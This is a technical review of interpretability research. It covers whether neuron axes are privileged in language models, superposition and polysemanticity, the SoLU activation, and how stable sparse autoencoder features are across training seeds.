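The difference is very consistent but small. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of a unit's variation, and a correlation of 0.25 for about 6%. Nearly all of the match between two models therefore remains after a random rotation, and a researcher could expect little from a unit just because it lies on one of the model's own axes. The 12 out of 12 result is also somewhat less impressive than it looks, because every pair includes the same reference model and several of the other models come from the same families.

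An average difference of 0.02 would result if every unit matched slightly better than a random direction does, or if one unit in 20 matched better by 0.4 and the rest matched no better. In the second case, a few coordinates would be well worth studying.

De Varda and colleagues then compared the models with human brains instead of with each other. Using brain scans of people reading the same sentences, they matched the models' coordinates with voxels (small volumes of tissue) in each person's language areas. A random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. All 12 models showed a drop in both experiments. The average drops were about 17% and 27%, compared with about 8% between models, but these percentages are large mainly because the correlations are so low to begin with. In absolute terms, rotation lowered the correlation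 no more here than it did between models.

#### Linguistic features

Matching coordinates with linguistic features tests what the coordinates represent, not whether separate networks converge on the same ones. De Varda and colleagues looked for the single coordinate that correlated best with each feature. The features included whether an invented word had the right ending, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a phrase named the right category, as in "caterpillars, and other insects". They also included human ratings of words for six senses, such as sight and touch, and for three aspects of emotion.

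| Feature | Advantage of the model's own axes over random ones | Models with an advantage | Score of the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The models' own axes again did slightly better than random ones. On grammar, the advantage was larger for agreement and irregular forms than for rules about sentence structure alone.

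The best rotation scored far higher than the models' own axes on every feature. From this, de Varda and colleagues conclude that the axes are "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available. The gap shows that single coordinates are poor detectors of these features, but not that another set of axes would describe everything in the stream better. A rotation can point an axis in any direction, so for a single feature, the best rotation only has to find the direction that predicts it best, as does any method that reads features from weighted sums of coordinates. One rotation also worked for all the features at once, but they amount to only 23 quantities, and the models have hundreds of axes to assign to them.

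The brain comparison gives a more demanding ceiling because one rotation has to fit many voxels. De Varda and colleagues used all the voxels in the language areas and obtained the following scores.

| | Random rotation | Model's own axes | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Second experiment | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

On this measure, the models' own axes are about a third of the way from random axes to the best ones.

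According to de Varda and colleagues, the axes of vision networks and sensory brain areas come much closer to the best rotation than those of language models' residual streams. They suggest that language may require each unit to serve more purposes at once. However, the layers also differ, because convolutional networks typically apply an activation function to each channel and a residual stream has none. Comparing vision networks with the MLP neurons of language models would better separate the effect of language from that of the layer type.

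#### Sparser readouts

De Varda and colleagues also looked at how many coordinates it takes to predict a feature. They trained a linear readout for each feature and calculated the kurtosis of its weights, which is high if a few coordinates carry most of the weight. In every model, the readouts were more concentrated along the model's own axes than along random ones. They had first put all coordinates on the same scale, so the size of a few very large coordinates can't alone explain the result.

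De Varda and colleagues suggest that a concentrated readout could help a model keep different kinds of information separate, so that using or updating one doesn't disturb another, but they did not test this. Their readouts are tools for measuring the stream, and the model's own later layers may use other combinations of coordinates.

#### How the match develops in training

If the architecture alone favoured the axes, they should have an advantage before training. De Varda and colleagues tested this on Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size, they compared two models with different random seeds at 29 points in training. At the start, the models' own axes matched better than random ones by 0.003 on average, which is not clearly different from zero. By the end the advantage was 0.014, and most of the increase came after the first 60 billion tokens.

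The advantage of the models' own axes over rotated ones grew even when the overall match did not. In all but the smallest models, the correlation along every kind of axis peaked early in training, then dropped and only partly recovered. In the two largest models, a rotation-independent measure of similarity rose throughout training, so two models can become more alike in their overall geometry while their individual coordinates match less well. The difference between the models' own axes and rotated ones is therefore a better guide to the effect of training than the raw correlation, which Brown and colleagues used for their image classifiers.

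Training with Adam is one possible cause, since Adam treats the residual stream's axes differently from other directions. If two models both place some of the same features near axes, the matching procedure will pair them even if they are in different coordinates.

### Do hard tasks force neurons to match?

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi offer a reason to expect shared neurons in layers that do have an activation function. They argue that a harder task has fewer solutions, so two networks that solve it are more likely to be alike. Their first theorem applies when two networks' values just before the activation function are linearly related at two adjacent layers, meaning that a matrix and a constant vector can turn one network's values into the other's for every input. The individual neurons of the earlier layer must then match, apart from their order and scale, if the task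 uses them.

With ReLU, each neuron in network A creates a bend in the next layer's values at the inputs where it switches on. Since the next layers of A and B are linearly related, B's values must bend at the same inputs, and B can only produce a bend where one of its own neurons switches on. So for each neuron in A, there is a neuron in B that is zero at the same inputs. B's neuron is also a linear function of A's neurons, so it must be a multiple of the matching neuron in A, because no other linear function of A's neurons is zero at exactly those inputs.

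For instance, if A's neurons read z₁ and z₂, B's could not read z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. B's bends would lie along the diagonals instead of the axes, and no matrix could line them up with A's. A similar argument works for softplus, with the function's curve in place of the bend.

A ReLU neuron counts as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its threshold and its outgoing weights are not all zero. Let m be the smallest number of used neurons that a network of the given architecture needs to reach a certain loss on the task, and let d be the width of the layer. The theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of the neurons match. If a task needs 40 neurons, at least 80% match in a layer of 50, but the guarantee falls to 10% in a layer of 400.

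The theorem makes the strong assumption that the networks are already linearly related. A second theorem assumes this only at the final layer and shows that the match then spreads backward one layer at a time. This requires each layer to be minimal, which roughly means that it has no redundant neurons. There are exceptions, but they make up a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that training does not pick weights evenly from this space and might favour the exceptions, although they see no reason why it should.

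#### Testing the theory against wide networks

The results of Brown and colleagues seem at first to contradict this theory. Their networks solved the same image task, but matched neurons were far from perfectly correlated, and at most widths they were less correlated than matched neurons in random networks. If the theory's conditions had held even approximately in every layer, most neurons should have had a close match.

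The conditions probably did not hold, because a network 32 times as wide as one that already classifies the images fairly well is unlikely to be minimal. For a fixed task and loss, the guaranteed lower limit, m/d, shrinks in inverse proportion to the layer's width, so the theory is compatible with a poor match in wide networks. It doesn't predict that the correlation should stay flat either, since it is compatible with almost any result above that limit.

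Trained pairs matched better than random pairs only in the narrowest networks, which have the fewest neurons to spare. This fits the theory, since we would expect it if the task forced neurons to match only when the network needs most of them. But the result comes from one width of one architecture, and narrow random networks also match each other poorly because each neuron has fewer candidates to match.

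Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d may be fairly high in practice. Larger models keep reaching a lower loss, which suggests that the added neurons are useful, and a lower target loss can require more neurons. This is plausible for language models, whose task is very broad, but a lower loss does not show how many neurons a given layer needs. They suggest measuring this by narrowing one layer at a time or removing its neurons until performance suffers. They haven't calculated the constants in the approximate versions of their theorems, so we can't yet use those theorems to predict how well the neurons of two real networks should match.

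A sharper test would make the task harder without changing the architecture, or make the network narrower without changing the task, and then compare trained networks with random and rotated ones. The theory predicts that the neurons' advantage over rotated axes will grow in both cases.

#### What the theory predicts for transformers

In a transformer, the theory applies to the MLP neurons, which have an activation function, and a version of it applies to whole attention heads. For the residual stream, it predicts only that two models' streams are linearly related, with no preferred axes. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why an earlier study found no shared axes in the residual streams of vision transformers.

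The small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found in language models therefore needs another explanation. They suggest that the residual stream may inherit it from the MLP neurons. A coordinate that receives most of its input from a few neurons will respond to much the same things as they do, and it will recur in other models if they do. Adam could encourage such concentrated connections because it adjusts each output weight separately. One could test whether the coordinates that match best across models are the ones that get most of their input from a few recurring MLP neurons.

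## Why can a neuron on a privileged axis still respond to unrelated things?

A neuron on a privileged axis can still respond to several unrelated things because the general theorem on activation functions restricts only how a layer's neurons can be rewritten, not which features each neuron's incoming weights make it respond to. For example, if one feature is the presence of a cat and another is the presence of a tree, ReLU(cat) and ReLU(cat + tree) are both ordinary ReLU neurons, and the architecture privileges their axes equally.

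*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) describes a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. Such a basis makes features more likely to align with neurons, but superposition can push them out of alignment. The paper uses small networks to show when each effect dominates.

### More features than dimensions

The networks compress a list of features x into a smaller hidden layer h and then try to rebuild the list:

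h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each feature is zero with some probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

I₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − xₙ′)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, or how much an error in it counts. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature.

With five features and two hidden dimensions, the network represented more features as they became sparser. When the features were always present, it represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as the pentagon described earlier.

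The dot products between the directions explain this order. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, the estimate of another feature before the bias and ReLU is the dot product of their two directions. For opposite directions of length 1 this is −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so the pair causes errors only when both features are present. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, which ReLU doesn't remove. This produces a false signal unless a negative bias cancels it, and that bias also weakens the true signals. The interference causes less error on average when features are rarely present.

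The hidden layer's axes in these equations are arbitrary because the layer has no activation function and rotating W leaves WᵀW unchanged. Elhage and colleagues also studied a version with h = ReLU(Wx), which privileges the neuron axes. Its neurons tended to represent one feature each when features were dense and several each when features were sparse.

### Three features on two ReLU neurons

A small example makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose an image may contain a cat, a car and a tree, each with a value of 1 if present and 0 if not. The hidden layer has two neurons:

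h₁ = ReLU(cat + tree − car)

h₂ = ReLU(car + tree − cat).

The next layer estimates the cat as ReLU(h₁ − h₂), the car as ReLU(h₂ − h₁) and the tree as ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). (The output weights here need not match the input weights, as they do in the networks above.)

| Present in the image | h₁ and h₂ | Estimates of cat, car and tree | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
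| Cat | 1 and 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 and 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Tree | 1 and 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Cat and tree | 2 and 0 | 2, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Car and tree | 0 and 2 | 0, 2, 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 and 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 |

Two neurons can represent three features as long as no more than one feature is present at a time. For example, one neuron can respond to cats and trees and the other to cars and trees, which makes both polysemantic. Features that appear together interfere with each other. A cat and a car cancel out, and a cat with a tree looks like a cat twice as strong.

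The alternative is to give the cat and the car a neuron each and ignore the tree. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, the best constant guess for the tree is p, which has an average squared error of p(1 − p). The shared code has an average squared error of 4p²(1 − p) + 2p³, which is lower when p is below about 0.22. Its error is 0.010 against 0.048 at p = 0.05, and 0.75 against 0.25 at p = 0.5.

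This boundary shifts with the importance of each object. The shared code always represents the tree correctly and all its errors are on the cat and the car, so it is worthwhile only if the tree matters enough. The tree must be at least 0.42 times as important as each of the other two at p = 0.1, but only 0.04 times as important at p = 0.01.

A neuron can be polysemantic even when its layer has as many neurons as features. For example, a layer that represents only cats and cars could use two neurons, ReLU(cat + car) and ReLU(car). The first responds to both, and the next layer could recover the cat by subtracting the second from the first.

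#### How far compression can go

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa et al., 2026) analyses how far a layer can compress n features into m neurons. If at most k features are present at once, random weights almost certainly allow the features to be recovered exactly once m reaches some constant multiple of k ln(n/k). For 10 active features out of 10,000, k ln(n/k) is only about 69. But exact recovery generally takes an iterative search, which a single layer of weights and an activation function can only approximate. A working network therefore probably can't compress this far.

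Superposition also makes networks look less alike than they are. Liu and colleagues show that if two networks store the same n features in m neurons through unrelated random matrices, even similarity measures that ignore rotations give roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n. With 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, that is about 0.1. This effect may not explain why the neurons of separately trained image classifiers match so poorly. Wider networks should need less compression unless the number of features grows too, but Brown and colleagues found that the match hardly changed as the networks became up to 32 times wider.

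### When separate neurons cost less

Even if a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own, training could leave features mixed. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) proves that nonnegative activations, combined with an energy penalty on both activations and weights, favour one feature per neuron.

Suppose a layer represents an object's horizontal position u and vertical position v, each of which is −1 or 1. If a neuron's activation can't be negative, it needs an offset to represent negative values. The layer could use the neurons u + 1 and v + 1. It could also rotate the features by 45 degrees to get (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, which each need an offset of √2 because they can be as low as −√2.

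| Positions that occur | Total average squared activation, separate neurons | Total average squared activation, mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations of −1 and 1, equally often | 4 | 6 |
| Only (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), equally often | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, the mixed neurons have a higher activation penalty because their offsets are larger. This difference depends on both the penalty and the requirement that activations be nonnegative. If activations could be negative, no offsets would be necessary, and the rotation would leave the total squared activation unchanged. Without the penalty, larger offsets wouldn't matter. The sum of squared feature weights is the same for both codes here, so a penalty on those weights would be the same too.

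In the second row, the two positions are never both far from zero, so the mixtures need an offset of only 0.71, while the separate neurons still need 1. Mixing now gives the lower total, even though u and v are uncorrelated. Conversely, making u and v correlated in the first row doesn't change either total, as long as all four combinations still occur.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) derives exact conditions under which a linear autoencoder with nonnegative, energy-efficient neurons represents different features in separate neurons. The conditions depend on whether the combinations of feature values that occur are spread out widely enough. Correlation leads neurons to mix features mainly when it rules out some extreme combinations.

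How well this applies to language models is uncertain. ReLU makes activations nonnegative and weight decay penalises weights, but ordinary training has no separate penalty on activations. GELU's outputs are never more than slightly negative, so it nearly meets the nonnegativity condition. A SwiGLU neuron can have large activations of either sign, so it needs no offset and the argument is much weaker for it.

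#### Symmetric data

Some data give no reason to prefer one set of features over another. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth study inputs spread evenly around a circle, using the four ReLU neurons described earlier, which encode the input equally well at every angle. If the neurons point up, down, left and right, an input in any of those four directions activates one neuron. If we rotate the neurons by 45 degrees, each of the same inputs activates two neurons equally.

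An energy cost doesn't settle the choice either, because for any input of length 1, the squared activations of the four neurons add up to 1 at every angle. In related experiments, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that gradient noise or an energy penalty could produce sparse codes that kept drifting between equivalent arrangements, including in networks trained on images. Only a task that treats some directions differently fixes the features, for example by giving vertical and horizontal a special meaning.

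### Accidents of initialisation

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2023) shows that unrelated features can end up sharing a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. For each feature, the random starting weights make one neuron represent it more strongly than the others do. Regularisation or noise can then concentrate the feature on that neuron. If the same neuron happens to start out strongest for two features, both can end up on it.

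If each of 100 features settles at random on one of 1,000 neurons, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. We should therefore expect about five pairs to share one, even though about 900 neurons remain unused. With 200 features, we should expect about 20. Some of these pairs will separate during training because they interfere. But if the two features have opposite signs on the neuron, they form an opposite pair like those in the toy model. ReLU removes the interference whenever only one is present, so there is little pressure to separate them.

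Accidental sharing and a shortage of dimensions can both occur, but they call for different remedies. Adding neurons removes a shortage but only makes accidental sharing rarer. If accidents were the whole explanation, the features that share a neuron should differ between training runs. Gong et al. (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, found patterns of interference that two small language models shared, and used them to change the behaviour of larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in predictable ways. That is hard to explain if polysemanticity is purely random.

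### An activation function designed to align features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make features line up with neurons by changing the activation function of a transformer's MLP layers. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x).

The softmax puts most of its weight on the largest values, so each neuron's output depends on the other neurons, and large values suppress small ones.

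A feature keeps more of its strength through SoLU if it lies along a neuron's axis than if it is spread over several neurons. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1.

SoLU alone made neurons much easier to interpret but reduced performance to about that of standard models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU restored performance and kept the gain in interpretability. In a blinded experiment, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of the neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in standard models. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

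The standard models presumably used GELU or a similar activation function, which also privileges the neuron axes. The increase from 35% to 60% must therefore come from how strongly the activation function rewards alignment with the axes, not just from whether it privileges them.

#### Features hidden by LayerNorm

Elhage and colleagues worried that SoLU had hidden some features instead of aligning them with neurons. LayerNorm rescales the whole vector, so (0.4, 0.2, 0, 0) and (4, 2, 0, 0) give the same result. If SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm can enlarge it again for the next layer. The researchers studied the activations before LayerNorm, where such a feature is small and easy to overlook.

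The algebra supports this concern. Softmax divides every exponential by the same total, and LayerNorm cancels that division, so

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x ⊙ exp(x)).

The suppression from dividing by the total disappears before the activations reach the next layer. The exponential still favours large values: activations of 4 and 2 differ by a factor of 2 before SoLU and about 15 afterward. But features spread over several neurons can survive, and Elhage and colleagues found both theoretical and experimental evidence that some did.

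"Softmax Linear Units" presents its results as moderate evidence for superposition. If a layer stores many features across shared neurons, suppressing those features should harm the model and restoring them should help. The evidence isn't conclusive, because LayerNorm, the step thought to restore the features, also controls the scale of the activations, which can make training easier for other reasons. LayerNorm was originally added to control that scale.

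### Related things that look unrelated

Whether a neuron is polysemantic also depends on what counts as one thing. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) examine neurons that activate for "bank" meaning both a lender and a riverside. Standard measures of superposition count this as two concepts in one neuron, but the neuron may just be detecting the word. They separate the effect of a shared word from that of a shared meaning, and argue that the measures fail to distinguish the two.

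Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, helped establish the case for superposition with a 2020 study of InceptionV1, an early image classifier. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that he and others misread the evidence, and that most apparent polysemanticity is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron begins by detecting one pattern and comes to detect related ones during training. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it combined unrelated things.

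His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he now explains this by the pointed, V-shaped contour in both. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

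Almost any set of images has something in common, so this explanation needs to predict new responses. The effect of rounded shapes is some evidence that it does. But calling the neuron a V detector doesn't fully explain its behavior if it responds more strongly to cats and cars than to other equally pointed objects.

#### Retraining the image model

Cammarata's retraining experiments are better evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He retrained the model with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Between 99% and 100% of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. If the original layer had been hard to interpret only because it had too few neurons for its features, the retrained layer should have been hard to interpret too.

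He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, rather than neurons that combined unrelated concepts, as superposition would predict. For example, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for each kind.

These results suggest that a shortage of neurons doesn't explain why neurons in this model respond to unrelated things. The improved architecture could still store some features outside the neurons that Cammarata examined, as the SoLU models seem to have done. An image classifier with a fixed set of categories may also need far fewer features than a language model.

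#### Language models

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose positive and negative activations mean different things counts as two poles. He calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis, and notes that the percentages depend on how he separates one job from two and how many weak activations he includes.

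In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of the neurons it studied interpretable. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata reexamined 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from better tools and different criteria. We don't know how much each contributed, so we can't tell how far the old figure underestimated the share of interpretable neurons.

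IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines "a single meaning" too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also doubts that such explanations can be complete. A neuron may have a clear main function but also have another effect when it activates in combination with other neurons.

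### Strong and weak activations

This disagreement is partly about how much a neuron's weaker activations matter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's important activations by the computations they supported. Most neurons had only one group, or had one group that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

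Weak activations matter more in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons. The largest needed 21.5%, which was still about twenty times as many neurons. An explanation that covers only the strongest few per cent of activations would leave out much of what these models use.

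*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated kinds of text: text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron raises the score of "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

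That finding is compatible with neurons that respond to unrelated things on different occasions. In the earlier example, h₁ responds to a cat in one image and a tree in another, and the next layer uses h₂ to tell them apart. Each activation of h₁ has a single cause unless both are present. We would therefore expect a low rate of simultaneous meanings both from sparse features in superposition and from neurons that each represent one feature.

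### Compression in the residual stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that in a well-trained transformer near its full capacity, something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. She also cites a result from splitting a model's weights into components, which yielded fewer active MLP components than MLP neurons.

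Her other reason is that the residual stream needs much more compression. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons (6,400 in each of its 48 layers) but only 1,600 residual stream dimensions. Even if every neuron represented exactly one feature, their output vectors could not all be at right angles to one another. Neurons reading the stream would then receive some interference from features they don't represent, though their activation functions could remove much of it when it was weak.

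Something similar may help explain why some functions have their own neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) speculate in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* that small, dedicated groups of neurons protect frequent computations that need precise answers, such as grammatical agreement, from interference by other functions. They did not test this. If they are right, the same layer could contain both dedicated and shared neurons, depending on how often the model uses each function and how serious an error would be.

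## Do learned dictionaries depend on the neuron basis?

Sparse autoencoders look for features along directions that can cross many neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained such autoencoders on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

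x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each entry of f is the strength of one dictionary feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths times λ, a number the researcher chooses. A larger λ makes the features sparser and the reconstruction worse. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on about 8 billion activation vectors.

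### Rotating the activations

Suppose we rotate every activation vector by Q before training. We can replace W_enc with W_encQᵀ, W_dec with QW_dec and b_dec with Qb_dec. Since QᵀQ is the identity matrix, the features are

ReLU(W_encQᵀ(Qx − Qb_dec) + b_enc) = f,

exactly as before. The reconstruction becomes Qx̂, so the error is Q(x − x̂), which has the same length as x − x̂. Both terms of the loss are therefore unchanged. Every dictionary for the original activations has a counterpart for the rotated ones, with the same features on every input, so the loss gives no preference to neuron axes.

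For example, let x be (3, 4), let λ be 2, and let one feature read and write the direction (0.6, 0.8) with an encoder bias of −1. Its strength is 5 − 1 = 4, the reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), and the loss is 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. The 53-degree rotation used earlier turns x into (−1.4, 4.8) and the feature's direction into (−0.28, 0.96), but the strength is still 4 and the loss is still 9.

The argument fails for matrices that stretch the space, because they change the length of the error. The method still suits the residual stream of a standard transformer, where the architecture allows only rotations and one overall scale. Two equivalent models get equivalent dictionaries there, as long as λ grows in proportion to the scale.

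The autoencoder doesn't have the same symmetries as the ReLU layer whose activations it is trained on. It is unaffected by rotations, which change what the layer computes, but it is sensitive to positive rescaling of neurons, which doesn't change what the layer computes. If we rescale a neuron so that its activation is 10 times as large, errors in that neuron count 100 times as much in the autoencoder's loss. GELU neurons have a fixed scale, so rescaling isn't a problem for them, but rotation still is.

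The autoencoder can still find neurons if each one is rarely active and varies independently of the others, because the neuron axes then give an efficient sparse code that training can discover in any coordinates. The method doesn't use the fact that the layer's nonlinearity acts along those axes. Since the loss doesn't favor them, a feature that lies on one is evidence about the activations.

Early results were also more mixed for MLP layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports many features that were easier to interpret than neurons, but many others were dead, meaning they never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features might be active enough to interpret.

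#### Training is not quite neutral

Training can depend on the neuron basis even when the loss does not. Bricken and colleagues used Adam, whose steps depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. They also drew each starting weight independently from a uniform distribution. Unlike Gaussian weights, which favour no direction, these weights fill a cube and slightly favour the directions of its corners.

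Neither choice changes which dictionary has the lowest loss, but either could affect which of the loss's many local minima training reaches. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation is more serious because it stretches the axes by different amounts, which changes the loss itself. Subtracting the mean vector or dividing every coordinate by the same number does not have this problem.

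One could test this directly by training autoencoders on several rotated copies of the same activations and comparing their features. If the features differed more than they do between autoencoders trained with different random seeds, the optimiser or the starting weights would be favouring particular axes.

### How often a feature is a neuron

In a commentary published with *Towards Monosemanticity*, Neel Nanda describes a replication on a one-layer GELU model. He looked at how each feature's decoder weights were spread over the neurons. About 4% of the features were each well described by a single neuron, and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The remaining 92% were dense mixtures.

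Nanda found this surprising, but 4% is far more than chance would produce. In a layer of 512 neurons, the largest coordinate of a random direction typically holds only about 2% of its squared length, so a random direction is almost never close to a single neuron. Nanda also reports that the neuron basis was still privileged as measured by kurtosis. So the neuron axes influence the dictionary's directions, although most directions lie far from any axis.

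One feature that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. The feature's direction is only mildly concentrated in the neuron basis. It has 27 coordinates of magnitude 0.1 or more, compared with about 12 for a random direction. The neuron that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who examined only neurons would probably have missed the feature.

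### The dictionary has axes too

A sparse autoencoder applies ReLU to each feature separately, so the general theorem on activation functions applies to its hidden layer. We can reorder the features or multiply them by positive numbers, but we cannot rotate them into one another. The method does not depend on the model's neuron axes and instead uses its own features as privileged axes.

Because features can be rescaled, training could make an L1 penalty arbitrarily small without switching off any of them. For example, multiplying a feature's encoder weights and bias by 0.01 and its decoder column by 100 leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but reduces a strength of 4 to 0.04 and cuts the penalty by 99%. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by giving every decoder column length 1, which also removes the rescaling symmetry, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained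 on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

Even with a fixed length, the penalty shrinks the features. If the true strength along a direction is s and the feature's learned strength is f, the loss for a single feature is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. In the earlier example, s is 5 and λ is 2, so the loss is lowest at f = 4, even though f = 5 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also says that the penalty rewards smaller values even when the same features are active.

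Newer autoencoders control the number of active features more directly.

- **TopK** keeps the k largest features on each input and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty, so it removes this cause of shrinkage. Rescaling one feature can now change which features make the top k, so only a common scale for all features passes through. A variant called BatchTopK fixes the average number over a batch, which lets complicated inputs use more features than simple ones.
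- **JumpReLU** gives each feature a learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Its penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths, so making them smaller gains nothing. Individual rescaling remains possible if the threshold changes by the same factor.

### Different seeds, different features

If a dictionary finds the features a model uses, retraining it should give the same dictionary in a different order. Paulo and Belrose tested this with two TopK autoencoders of 32,768 features, trained on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

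Features were paired one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the others.

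Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automatic test. A second run may therefore not find the same feature, even if its meaning is clear.

The rotation argument alone doesn't explain this disagreement, because both autoencoders are trained on the same activations in the same coordinates. But if some rotation Q leaves the distribution of activations unchanged, a dictionary and its rotated version have the same loss on the same data, and only the starting weights can determine which one training finds.

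#### Shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence for something close to this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

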